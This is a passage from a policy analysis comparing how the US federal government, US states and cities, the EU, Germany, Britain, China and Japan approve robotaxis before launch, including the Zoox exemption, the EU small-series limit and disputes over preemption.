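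NHTSA is also getting outside help through the A2SCEND consortium, a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE. The consortium is to develop performance standards that could inform a single national standard. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety responded that this work should not substitute for binding rules made through the normal federal process. The concern is reasonable, because that process obliges NHTSA to publish its proposal and consider objections from anyone, while a consortium can choose whose views to consider.

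### Zoox, Tesla and the missing pedals

One robotaxi company, Amazon-owned Zoox, does need federal permission for its commercial service because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox at first declared that the vehicle met the federal standards. According to NHTSA's closing report, the agency inspected two of the vehicles and told Zoox in December 2024 that it had found multiple apparent breaches. Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025, on condition that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards.

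A paid service needed a different exemption. Before granting it, NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The applicant must also meet one of four legal tests. Zoox relied on the test for vehicles that are at least as safe overall as compliant ones but that the standards would keep off the market. NHTSA (2026) granted an exemption that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and waives parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of protecting passengers in a crash.

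Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year under its two-year exemption, according to Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026). It may not sell any of them to the public. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, its remote operators must work in the United States, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption over a major safety problem (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox must also publish a map of where its vehicles operate (Carscoops, 2026).

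NHTSA can also change the terms of an exemption over time. It used to set any conditions once, for the whole life of the exempted vehicle. For Zoox, it issues "operational authorizations" suited to what the ADS can do at the time, and it can widen them later. This is close to a federal licence for an operating domain. A company might begin with low speeds in one small area and ask for wider permission once its technology has improved.

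Federal scrutiny of a robotaxi's driving before launch currently depends on the car's physical design. The standards waived for Zoox concern equipment such as wipers and mirrors, but several of the conditions NHTSA attached to the exemption concern how and where the robotaxi drives. If Zoox had put the same software into a car with a steering wheel, it would have needed no exemption, and NHTSA would have had no occasion to impose conditions before launch.

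NHTSA is meanwhile changing the standards so that fewer vehicles will need exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people will never drive, which would help both Tesla and Zoox (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). These vehicles would still have to meet the same braking performance requirements. Proposals in March and April covered gear displays, defrosters, wipers and the position of the tyre label. A draft from October would update the lighting standard for vehicles without steering wheels and allow optional cyan lamps that show when the ADS is in control (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*).

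Each of these changes is sensible by itself, since a car that nobody drives has little need for mirrors. But once a vehicle without pedals can meet every standard, its maker will not need an exemption, and NHTSA will no longer be able to attach conditions to one. If the design rules change before the competency rule is ready, new companies will be able to launch without any federal check on how their vehicles drive.

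After the Zoox decision, InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need a similar approval for its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin, Texas, without going through the approval process, and by September NHTSA was investigating whether the company had broken the safety standards, according to Bode (2026). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, took the investigation as a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla".

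Under self-certification, the manufacturer judges first whether its cars comply, so they can be on the road while NHTSA is still working out whether they do. Past cases give companies little reason to wait for an exemption. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, applied for one for its Origin shuttle and never received it. Zoox certified its own vehicle, was investigated, and later received two exemptions. NHTSA says its new process is faster, which should make applying first more attractive, but its treatment of Tesla will probably matter more to the next company with an unusual vehicle.

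### How the states differ

Any approval of a vehicle's driving before launch has to come from a state, unless the vehicle needs a federal exemption. Ahsan and colleagues compared nine states and the District of Columbia, using statutes, agency documents and interviews, and sorted most of them into three groups. The first group applies ordinary vehicle law, the second adds paperwork and reporting, and the third requires a permit. As of January 2026, Georgia was in the first group, Arizona in the second and California in the third.

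| | Georgia | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Maker certifies compliance; registration; insurance | The same basics, plus a written statement and a plan for dealing with police | Permits from two agencies |
| Does the state approve the service? | No | No | Yes |
| Reports after launch | None specific to automated vehicles | Crashes, to the police | Collisions, ADS disengagements, quarterly and financial reports |
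| Ways to stop a company | No special procedure | Suspend or restrict registration; order it to cease | Suspend or revoke permits |

In Georgia, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards, complies with state law, and can reach a minimal risk condition. Vehicles lawfully registered as automated in another state can also drive in Georgia. A company with its registration and insurance in order could start a driverless service the day after deciding to.

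Arizona also issues no approval, but it requires more information. The company must write to the state transport department, affirming much the same things, and file a plan telling police how to deal with its vehicles. If the department finds that a vehicle is probably not in safe mechanical condition, the company has to certify that it has corrected the problem, or the state can suspend or restrict the registration. These rules let officials act after a failure, but don't show them beforehand how the software drives.

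The third group is loosely defined. Ahsan and colleagues put Pennsylvania in it, although they also describe its system as self-certification with elaborate guidelines. Texas belongs there because it has required state authorization for driverless vehicles since September 2025, but its law is short. It requires such things as a recording device and defines no operating domain. The District of Columbia is the most restrictive and still requires a human safety driver. Two states fit none of the groups. Michigan requires proof of insurance before testing but has no permit system, and Wyoming only encourages companies to notify it before they arrive. Several of the ten also bar their cities from adding their own rules.

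Most of these states treat compliance with the federal standards as a starting point and accept the maker's own declaration as evidence. Texas asks for this declaration as part of an application. NHTSA leaves the operation of vehicles to the states, except where it grants an exemption. A company can therefore satisfy a state by declaring compliance with federal standards that don't cover driving, and satisfy NHTSA without describing how its vehicles drive. Relying on such declarations is awkward for Texas in Tesla's case, because NHTSA is investigating whether the company complies with the federal standards.

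### California's two agencies

California requires more than any other state in the comparison. A company that wants to carry passengers needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the vehicle and its technology, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the passenger service. The DMV issues its permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver, to testing without one, to deployment. The CPUC issues its permits only after the DMV has issued the ones they depend on.

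The CPUC also issues permits in stages, with separate permits for pilots and full deployment, each with or without a driver. An applicant for deployment must show its DMV permit, 30 days of testing on California roads, a description of the operating domain, a plan for collisions and for working with the police, and a passenger safety plan. Companies must renew their ordinary licence to carry passengers every three years.

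California's DMV and CPUC review different aspects of a robotaxi service. If a company wants to let strangers share a ride, the car drives exactly as before, so the DMV has little to review. But a passenger could now be alone at night with a stranger and no driver, and the CPUC treats shared rides as a material change that needs new approval. If the company wants to drive in fog for the first time, the operating domain changes and the review starts with the DMV.

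The CPUC can amend, suspend or revoke the pilot permit it issued to Zoox in February 2025 (CPUC, 2025). Zoox may not sell or transfer the permit, and it needs separate authorization to serve airports. InsideEVs reported that after NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, Zoox still needed permits from both California agencies before it could launch a paid service in the state. A company with an unusual vehicle therefore has three regulators and must meet NHTSA's operating conditions as well as the state's.

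California's officials review a company's plans, records and own testing, but they do not test how the cars drive. Like any assessor of a safety case, they have to judge evidence that the applicant has chosen. The permit system lets the state refuse applications and gives it a steady supply of reports. Because an agency can suspend a permit, companies also have a strong reason to answer its questions.

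In April 2026 California revised its rules. According to the Eno Center, the state changed what companies must report, updated the requirements for emergencies and for plans to work with first responders, and made driverless freight possible. The first lawsuit came that summer and concerned trucks. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies, alleging that the DMV had not properly analysed the economic and human costs of automated trucking. The suit does not target robotaxis, but a win for the union could give opponents of driverless taxis a similar argument about the next set of rules.

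### Should there be one national rule?

Companies that want to run the same car in every state would rather deal with one set of rules. Congress could give them that through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. The Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* lists several narrower bills that members of Congress introduced in 2025. One would have updated the vehicle standards, another would have overridden state rules for driverless trucks, and a third would have made companies report more safety data.

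The main bill on passenger vehicles is Representative Latta's *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026). The draft dated 5 January would define NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS. According to the Eno Center, it relies on the manufacturer's safety case rather than a government standard. It would also preempt state and local rules that prohibit the deployment of automated passenger vehicles.

Together, those two clauses would make the safety case, which the maker writes, the main protection before launch, because a state could not refuse the vehicle. Its value would depend on whether anyone at NHTSA has the time, skill and power to reject it. Much would also depend on the meaning of "prohibit". The District of Columbia's requirement for a safety driver looks like a ban on driverless service. A California permit is harder to classify because it lets companies operate but an agency can refuse it. A company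 that was refused a permit would surely argue that this amounted to a prohibition.

The industry argues for federal rules on grounds of cost and speed. The members of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association include Waymo, Zoox, Uber, Ford and General Motors. In a 2025 survey from the association, cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93% of the industry's chief executives called a federal policy framework the most consequential step towards safe deployment. The argument has some merit, because a company expanding from Georgia to Arizona to California meets new forms, reports and officials in each state, and learns little in one that helps with the next. But the survey is better evidence of what executives want than of whether the patchwork of state rules is holding them back, and Waymo reached 15 cities under those rules. The burden probably falls harder on smaller companies, which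 have fewer lawyers to cover the same number of states.

The Transportation Department supports the industry's position on preemption, with some conditions. In a letter to Congress on 22 July 2026, quoted by Fischer, Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme with power to override state laws, and for an end to "restrictive deployment caps". He also wanted mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, which would go beyond current federal rules. The strategy that followed in September did not change state powers, since a policy document cannot take them away.

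Safety groups object that companies would be overseeing themselves, and they want binding federal requirements first. The states' case is that they have experience, having regulated driverless cars without a federal framework. The Eno Center argues that cities and states that already have robotaxis should inform the federal rules, noting that problems between driverless cars and first responders came to light in the cities where the cars were first deployed. States that have not yet opened their roads to driverless cars can also learn from those that have. Charles Allen, the District of Columbia councilmember behind a 2026 bill to permit driverless services, sees an advantage in following other places.

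Unions are concerned about what happens to people who drive for a living, which no vehicle standard would address. Allen's bill would tax automated vehicles by the mile and split the money between a fund for workers and public transport. Companies broadly supported the bill but worried about the tax and the bill's cap on vehicle numbers. A federal law against prohibiting automated vehicles might leave such a tax in place, though a low enough cap could start to resemble a prohibition.

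The SELF DRIVE Act stalled in the spring of 2026, when a House committee left it out of the big transport bill it was advancing. That bill included a framework for automated trucks, with a manufacturer's safety case and a way to override stricter state laws. The Eno Center thought the current Congress was unlikely to pass a separate law for passenger vehicles. Members facing midterm elections had little to gain from a contentious vote, and neither party had settled its position on jobs or on overriding the states.

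The weak point in the case for preemption is timing. If Congress overrode the states now, state checks would end at once, but the federal driving test would arrive around 2029 at best. Existing vehicle law is more cautious. Once a federal safety standard is in force, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A finished federal competency rule would therefore displace some state requirements without a new act of Congress, and only when there was a federal test to replace them. Courts would still have to decide where vehicle performance ends and traffic law begins, since stopping for a school bus involves both.

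## How do Europe, Britain and Asia approve them?

The European Union, Britain, China and Japan all require some form of approval before an automated vehicle enters service. The US state of Georgia, by contrast, lets a company put an ordinary car with an added ADS into service without any official judging how it drives. In Germany, the company would need one approval for the car, another for the streets and a licence to carry passengers before its first paid ride. The four jurisdictions differ over who approves the vehicle, who approves where it operates, what evidence the company must provide and who can withdraw permission.

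A company that wants to run 100 robotaxis in one city is a useful test case. If each car drives 200 miles a day, the fleet covers 20,000 miles a day and 7.3 million a year.

### The European Union's limit of 1,500

A carmaker in the EU takes its design to the approval authority of a member state, and the resulting type approval is valid across the Union. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, sets the technical rules for an ADS. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. The maker documents its safety concept, the authority audits its safety management system, and the vehicle goes through tests. The test scenarios include turning and crossing traffic and specify distances for the car to keep, so Europe checks left turns, which no American federal standard covers.

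The regulation does not require streets to be approved separately. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the maker must instead show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating area over its whole life. National governments still control traffic and local transport services, so an approved vehicle may need further permission before it can carry passengers. If it proves dangerous, the authority that approved it can withdraw the approval. Other countries can restrict it on their own roads while the Commission settles the disagreement.

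The tightest constraint is on numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that driverless vehicles have come to market since 2022 through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules as long as registrations of each vehicle type stay within 1,500 a year across the Union. The company with 100 robotaxis is well within the limit, but it would exceed it by registering fleets of that size, all of one type, for 16 cities in one year. Pony.ai had about 1,700 vehicles and aimed for 3,500 by the end of 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Adding those 1,800 or so vehicles in Europe in one year with a single model would also exceed the limit.

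The Commission meant the limit to be temporary. In July 2022 it told a member of the European Parliament that driving safely without a driver was still technically hard, that small series would let it gather experience quickly, and that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The first change, in March 2026, lifted the limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added valet parking to the list of systems that carmakers can have approved for unlimited production. The Commission now considers large-scale deployment of fully automated vehicles possible, and it describes valet parking as the start. On 30 June 2026, Volkswagen was still lobbying to end the limit for other automated vehicles, according to an entry in the German Lobbyregister, *Unterstützung der Möglichkeit,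 autonome Fahrzeuge in Europa zuzulassen* (2026).

The rules for automated parking are much closer to a brake test than any rules for robotaxis. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h, and it has to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path ahead. Carmakers called a similar ban in the UN draft unachievable, but it is more reasonable in a car park, where a slow car can stop within a few metres. Testers put an object behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space and check that the car stops for it. The approval authority sets the pass marks, but the maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest road user that the system can detect, and so partly decides how hard the test is. The authority would have to notice if the chosen object was too tall to represent a toddler.

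Union-wide approval also lets one country's judgement spread to the others. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors in Brussels could allow hands-off driving in cities with a driver-assistance system, based on a single national approval. Robotaxis raise the same worry to a lesser degree, because each country still controls the services on its own streets.

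A permit to test automated vehicles is valid only in the country that issued it. The German supplier Continental asked for countries to recognise each other's test permits. In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026).

### Does the AI Act apply to cars?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The German Bundestag's research services, citing a German legal article, report that the Act treats automated driving systems as high-risk and requires strict documentation and transparency from their makers. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a partnership of European transport companies and public bodies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties begin for AI inside products such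 as vehicle safety components.

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles, because Article 2(2) limits its effect on products covered by certain older safety laws, including vehicle type approval. Carmakers should therefore not need to file a second set of paperwork under the Act in 2028. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those older laws. These requirements cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. For example, a duty for robotaxi companies to check whether their training data contained enough wheelchair users would come from a future version of Regulation 2022/1426, and the type-approval authority would enforce it.

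This arrangement spares companies from answering to two regulators for the same software. It also means the Act adds little to the oversight of robotaxis until the Commission rewrites the vehicle rules, and the Commission has some discretion over how much of the Act to include in them.

The Act applies more directly to some software outside the car. According to ERTICO, high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems such as traffic management from 2 December 2027. The amending law of July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only convenience or performance. ERTICO counts route optimisation among the excluded systems. Software that decides where a robotaxi fleet sends its empty cars would probably be excluded too, even though those decisions affect how much traffic a street carries.

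### Germany approves the car and the streets

Germany passed its law on Level 4 driving in 2021, before the EU had any rules on the subject, and added a detailed regulation in 2022. The law lets a vehicle drive itself only in an approved operating area. The maker applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit for the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, applies to the state authority for approval of the area. The company also needs a passenger transport licence and a base in Germany. Each authority can revoke the permit or approval it granted.

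The statute does not define what an operating area must look like, because lawmakers wanted to allow many kinds. Since 2024 a federal guide has recommended criteria for judging whether an area is suitable. At a demonstration of the process in Berlin in June 2026, the TÜV association, whose members inspect vehicles in Germany, simulated a real drive by a research car from the Technical University of Munich. The German car magazine *Auto Bild* called it a driving test for robotaxis (Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren*).

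Reviewing the streets separately can catch problems that a review of the car will miss. In the left-turn example, the company assumed that oncoming drivers kept to 50 km/h. An assessor at the KBA has no particular reason to doubt that. An assessor at the state authority could ask for speed measurements on that road, find drivers doing 65, and refuse to include the junction until the company changed its rule.

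German law also creates the role of "technical supervision" for driverless cars, filled by a natural person who can switch off the ADS from outside and approve its manoeuvres. When a robotaxi gets stuck behind the double-parked van, it enters a minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on. It then suggests manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for judging the situation. If the supervisor approves crossing the solid line, the car must check the instruction itself and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. If the radio link fails, the car must return to its minimal risk condition.

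The supervisor provides remote assistance with legal duties attached, and does not have to watch the car constantly. At Waymo's Californian rate of 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 200 miles a day would need help about 98 times a day, or roughly four times an hour. A small team could handle that on an average day, but perhaps not during a storm or a street festival, when many cars might stop at once. The keeper must also have each vehicle checked every day before it sets off. In a 2024 study, companies told researchers at the Fraunhofer institute that the qualifications required of supervisors and of the staff who do these checks were too demanding.

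Five years after the law passed, Germany was still mainly issuing test permits. On 27 April 2026, the KBA told Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. Around 15 public transport projects were testing automated buses and shuttles. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reported in July that Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia was offering free rides there with safety operators on board. Volkswagen expects the KBA to approve driverless operation in Hamburg by 2027, according to TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move*. Public transport operators in Berlin, Hamburg and Munich plan to have their first fully approved shuttles and buses in 2028, and about 2,000 vehicles by 2035.

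Industry groups have several explanations for the wait. Some fear that each federal state will develop its own procedure, so a service crossing from Hamburg into the next state would have to satisfy two authorities. VDV, the association of public transport companies, argues that a software update that only makes the ride more comfortable should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system. That is fair for a new seat-heating menu, but comfort is harder to separate from safety in a learned driving model, since retraining the car to brake more gently also changes its stopping distance.

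### Britain's permits and its future regime

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives both before and after it goes on the road. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

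The Act requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which sets the safety standard. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them.

Comparing a robotaxi with a competent and careful driver sets a demanding standard. The average safety record of human drivers includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a robotaxi could beat that average and still drive worse than an attentive person. British courts already use this standard to judge careless driving, but a magistrate applies it to a single act after hearing what happened, while an official authorising a robotaxi has to apply it to millions of future miles. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on how the statement and regulations under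 the Act translate the standard into evidence that a company can produce.

A company could meet the first aim and still undermine the second. In California, Waymo's cars recently drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, so each mile with a passenger took about 1.9 miles of driving. If everyone in those cars would otherwise have driven themselves by the shortest route, the robotaxis' crash rate per mile could be at most about 52% of those drivers' rate without increasing the number of crashes. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, almost any crash rate would make the roads more dangerous. Regulators would miss this effect if they assessed only how one car drives.

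The government plans to bring in the regulations for the full regime in 2027. Until then, companies can apply under a pilot scheme to run commercial services without a safety driver, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles the permits for the transport secretary. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives cities a veto that most American cities lack.

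The scheme allows driverless rides, but none of the services that had started by the beginning of November 2026 were driverless. Uber and the British company Wayve launched rides in London on 3 September with a trained, licensed driver on board, and those cars legally count as ordinary private hire vehicles. The ride-hailing app Freenow and Baidu's Apollo Go began testing in the borough of Brent on 28 July with safety operators. The companies expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether those rides will be driverless.

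### China's national standard

China has separate national and local systems of approval. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle models makers may produce and sell. In November 2023 it and three other ministries opened a national pilot for Level 3 and 4 vehicles. A carmaker applies jointly with the company that will use the vehicles and the city where they will run, and the ministries can suspend a pilot if problems arise. Robotaxi fleets grew mainly under permits from city governments.

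The first national approvals were narrow. In December 2025 the ministry allowed two Level 3 saloons onto public roads, as China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports. The model from Changan may drive itself in a single lane in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h, on certain expressways in Chongqing. The one from Arcfox, a brand of the carmaker BAIC, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain highways in Beijing. In each case the ministry both approved the car and named the roads, two decisions that Germany gives to separate authorities.

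China is preparing a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4. In June 2026, China Daily reported that the standard was finalised and going through approval, but Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported the same day that the ministry was still "accelerating the formulation" of such standards. The standard builds on the UN regulation, sets clearer safety baselines for each level and requires makers to train and inform users. This last requirement matters mostly for Level 3 cars, whose drivers may trust them too much.

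It also includes standardised test scenarios, whereas the UN texts leave each maker to choose and justify its own. Fixed scenarios make companies easier to compare and give inexperienced officials something definite to check. However, engineers can prepare for them, as they can for any fixed list of tests. The ministry can reduce this problem by combining the scenarios with road tests and audits, as the UN approach does.

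According to Ahsan and colleagues, Chinese regulators also ask for tests on closed courses and public roads, cybersecurity reviews, storage of data inside the country, and real-time access to the vehicles' data. A regulator with live data can notice a problem without waiting for the company to report it. Ahsan and colleagues consider opaque decisions, differences between cities and heavy data obligations to be weaknesses of the system. Outsiders can see that a company received a permit, but often not the evidence that persuaded the official.

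### Japan and elsewhere in Asia

In Japan the vehicle and the operation also need separate approval. The transport ministry approves the ADS for a stated operating domain. According to Ahsan and colleagues, the file for the ministry's first approval of a Level 3 car, from Honda in 2021, included a safety case, a hazard analysis, a map of the operating domain, tests of the backup hardware and an assessment of how the car communicates with its driver.

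Since April 2023, Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has required a further permit for Level 4 vehicles. The company applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, with a plan stating where, when and how the vehicles will run. It must also appoint a supervisor, who can work remotely. The commission asks the local mayor for an opinion and must be satisfied that the service will not seriously hinder other traffic and will improve convenience or welfare for local residents. It can suspend or cancel the permit.

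That last condition sets Japan apart from Britain and Germany, because Japanese officials must judge whether the service is useful to local residents as well as whether it is safe. A company whose 100 robotaxis would duplicate a busy railway might find it harder to win approval than one serving a suburb that has lost its buses.

Japan's first permit, in May 2023, went to the small town of Eiheiji for low-speed carts on a fixed path, with a top speed of 12 km/h. That October, one of them hit a parked bicycle, causing slight damage, and the service stopped until the following March. Officials had approved this one vehicle for this one path at low speed, and it still failed to respond to an ordinary object. Ahsan and colleagues consider Japan's process thorough but slow, and doubt that such individual approvals can scale up. Waymo plans to open in Tokyo in 2027, which will test whether they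 can.

Singapore also approves a safety case for each operating domain. It requires tests in simulation and looks closely at remote operators. South Korea combines type approval with pilot zones. Dubai requires certification by an independent third party, and Ahsan and colleagues rate its process the fastest outside China.

### One company, 100 cars

| | Germany, under EU rules | Britain | China | Japan |
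|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the vehicle? | The KBA | The transport secretary, once the full regime starts | The industry ministry | The transport ministry |
| Who approves the place? | The state authority | The permit agency, with local consent for taxi-like services | City governments; ministries in the national pilot | The prefecture's public safety commission |
| Main evidence | Safety documents, audit, tests; a separate assessment of the area | Safety evidence for a pilot permit; the 2027 regulations will set the rest | Scenario, track and road tests; data access | Safety case, operating plan, supervisor |
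| Who can withdraw permission? | Each authority, for its own approval | The transport secretary | The ministries and the city | The commission, or the ministry for the vehicle |
| Latest known state | No Level 4 operating permits (April 2026) | Rides with a person on board (November 2026) | Large driverless fleets | Small services on fixed routes |

For a company with 100 cars ready to deploy, China has the most experience granting approval, and Germany is clearest about what the company must submit. Britain currently requires the fewest permissions, but the service would run on an interim permit under a scheme that the government plans to replace in 2027. In Japan, the company would have to explain how the service would benefit the city.

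The systems differ more when the company wants to open in a second city. In Germany the vehicle permit stays valid, and only the new area needs approval. In Japan the company submits a new plan to a different commission. In China the second city may have different requirements, and in Britain the company may face a local authority that can refuse permission. In the United States, a company in Georgia could simply expand to the next town, while one in California would check whether its permits covered the town.

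A company's experience in its first city helps it most in later cities under the German system, which assesses the car separately from the area where it will operate. The KBA, the federal regulator, does not have to reassess how the car detects pedestrians, and the state can concentrate on whether its own junctions have something the car has not encountered before, such as trams that run against the traffic. The drawback is that whether a car can handle a junction depends on both the car and the junction, and each authority may assume that the other has checked the combination.

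### Is approval before launch slower?

China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in an AFP report published by Business Recorder. Europe was just starting its trials, seven years behind schedule. Moia has complained that Europe focuses on regulation while America and China benefit from a leaner approach.

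Requiring approval before launch evidently does not keep fleets small. China requires it, and its fleets are comparable to the American ones. Apollo Go has about as many cars as Waymo, roughly 3,000, spread over 27 Chinese cities and Dubai. California has the strictest permit system among the American states that allow driverless service, yet Waymo drives more than 33 million miles a quarter there. Dubai requires outside certification and still moves quickly. Fleet size probably depends more on how quickly the authority answers and how many cars it then allows.

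Germany's experience with Level 3 also suggests that approval is not to blame for the slow rollout. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained KBA approval for systems that let the driver look away on the motorway, and sold them as an option costing about €6,000. In early 2026 both companies dropped Level 3 from their new models, citing high costs and low demand. France passed laws for Level 4 about as early as Germany but had no robotaxi trials scheduled in June 2026. Even where the law permits driverless cars, they won't arrive if no company has a system ready, or if the companies that do are working elsewhere.

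The evidence that regulation is the main obstacle comes largely from the companies that have to comply. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that the studies they reviewed often rely on industry opinion, so adding them to the industry's statements partly counts the same view twice. Companies and studies most often call for common rules across countries, and several also call for an end to the small-series limit. Few call for abolishing approval itself. Kizilirmak (2026) notes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that Germany already allows robotaxis in principle.

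Approval adds some delay. The Commission planned rules for larger series by 2024 but had still not lifted the limit on series size for robotaxis by June 2026. That could reasonably lead a company to invest in Texas first. Nobody has measured how much of Europe's gap comes from such rules and how much from having fewer companies with a working system.

### Is it safer?

There is even less evidence on safety. Ahsan and colleagues call the European framework the most complete and harmonised, but they compare what the rules require and have no crash figures by type of regime. Germany had no approved Level 4 vehicles in April, so it had no driverless crash rate to compare with Arizona's or to use in judging the quality of its assessment.

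A single approved fleet would not help much either. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that people drive. At that rate, the company's 100 robotaxis, driving 7.3 million miles a year, would be involved in a death about once every 11 years. A city could approve a fleet three times as deadly as human drivers and go several years without a death. Minor collisions would show up much sooner, but countries define and report them differently.

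The best argument for approval before launch is that it can catch foreseeable mistakes before they hurt anyone. A scenario test might have caught Waymo's trouble with school buses. But the careful process at Eiheiji failed to prevent a problem with a bicycle, which was also a foreseeable object. Approval also delays launch, which makes roads less safe if the cars drive better than the people they would replace, but prevents harm if they drive worse.

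A fairer comparison may soon be possible. Besides Tokyo, Waymo aims to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027, and Spain has cleared it to test there, according to EconoTimes. If Waymo uses similar software in cities that require approval before launch and cities that don't, researchers could compare what each authority asked it to change and whether the changes reduced crashes. The authorities would need to publish their objections as well as their permits.

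## What can a city decide?

A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place holds up buses, and sometimes city fire engines, on a street that the city maintains. But the city usually had no part in licensing the car and cannot order it off the road. In Japan, the police commission asks the mayor for an opinion before it approves a driverless service, but most American cities are not asked.

In *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a research report for Washington DC's transport department, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that automated vehicles can leave gaps in oversight because they blur the traditional distinction between vehicle and driver. Cities could regulate taxis by limiting the number of cabs, setting fares, and taking away the licence of a driver who refused wheelchair users. None of those powers applies to software that a state has already approved.

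### When the state shuts the city out

Preemption affects cities at least as much as states. Ahsan and colleagues found that a Texas law, SB 2205, explicitly prohibits local governments from regulating driverless vehicles. In Pennsylvania, only the state transport department has authority over them, and municipalities may not enact their own rules. If Austin's council disliked how Tesla's robotaxis stopped for passengers, it could repaint the kerb or complain to the state, but it could not require a permit or limit the number of robotaxis.

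The Texas ban dates from 2017, a year after Uber and Lyft left Austin because the city required fingerprint checks for drivers and its voters backed the rule. After that dispute, the legislature also took away Texas cities' power to regulate ride-hailing.

California's constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has assigned to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi companies as passenger carriers. Cities still license ordinary taxis, so San Francisco can revoke a taxi's permit but not a Waymo's.

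San Francisco tested this arrangement in 2023. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. City officials had asked for a slower expansion, partly because the cars had got in firefighters' way. The city asked the commission to reconsider and went to court that December. Cruise was off the streets by then, but only because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its permits in October, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. The challenge did not overturn Waymo's permit, and the commission has since let the company expand. A state senator's 2024 bill to give cities their own permitting powers also failed.

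San Francisco had failed to get a gradual rollout as a government, but it got one at its airport as the owner. In 2025 the airport gave Waymo a permit that began with staff at the wheel and moved in stages towards public rides.

### Minneapolis and its human monitors

Minnesota has no clear law on driverless cars. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) reports that legislators from both parties agreed in spring 2026 that the state needed one, but disagreements about safety and the effect on the local economy kept them from passing one. Waymo was already testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel.

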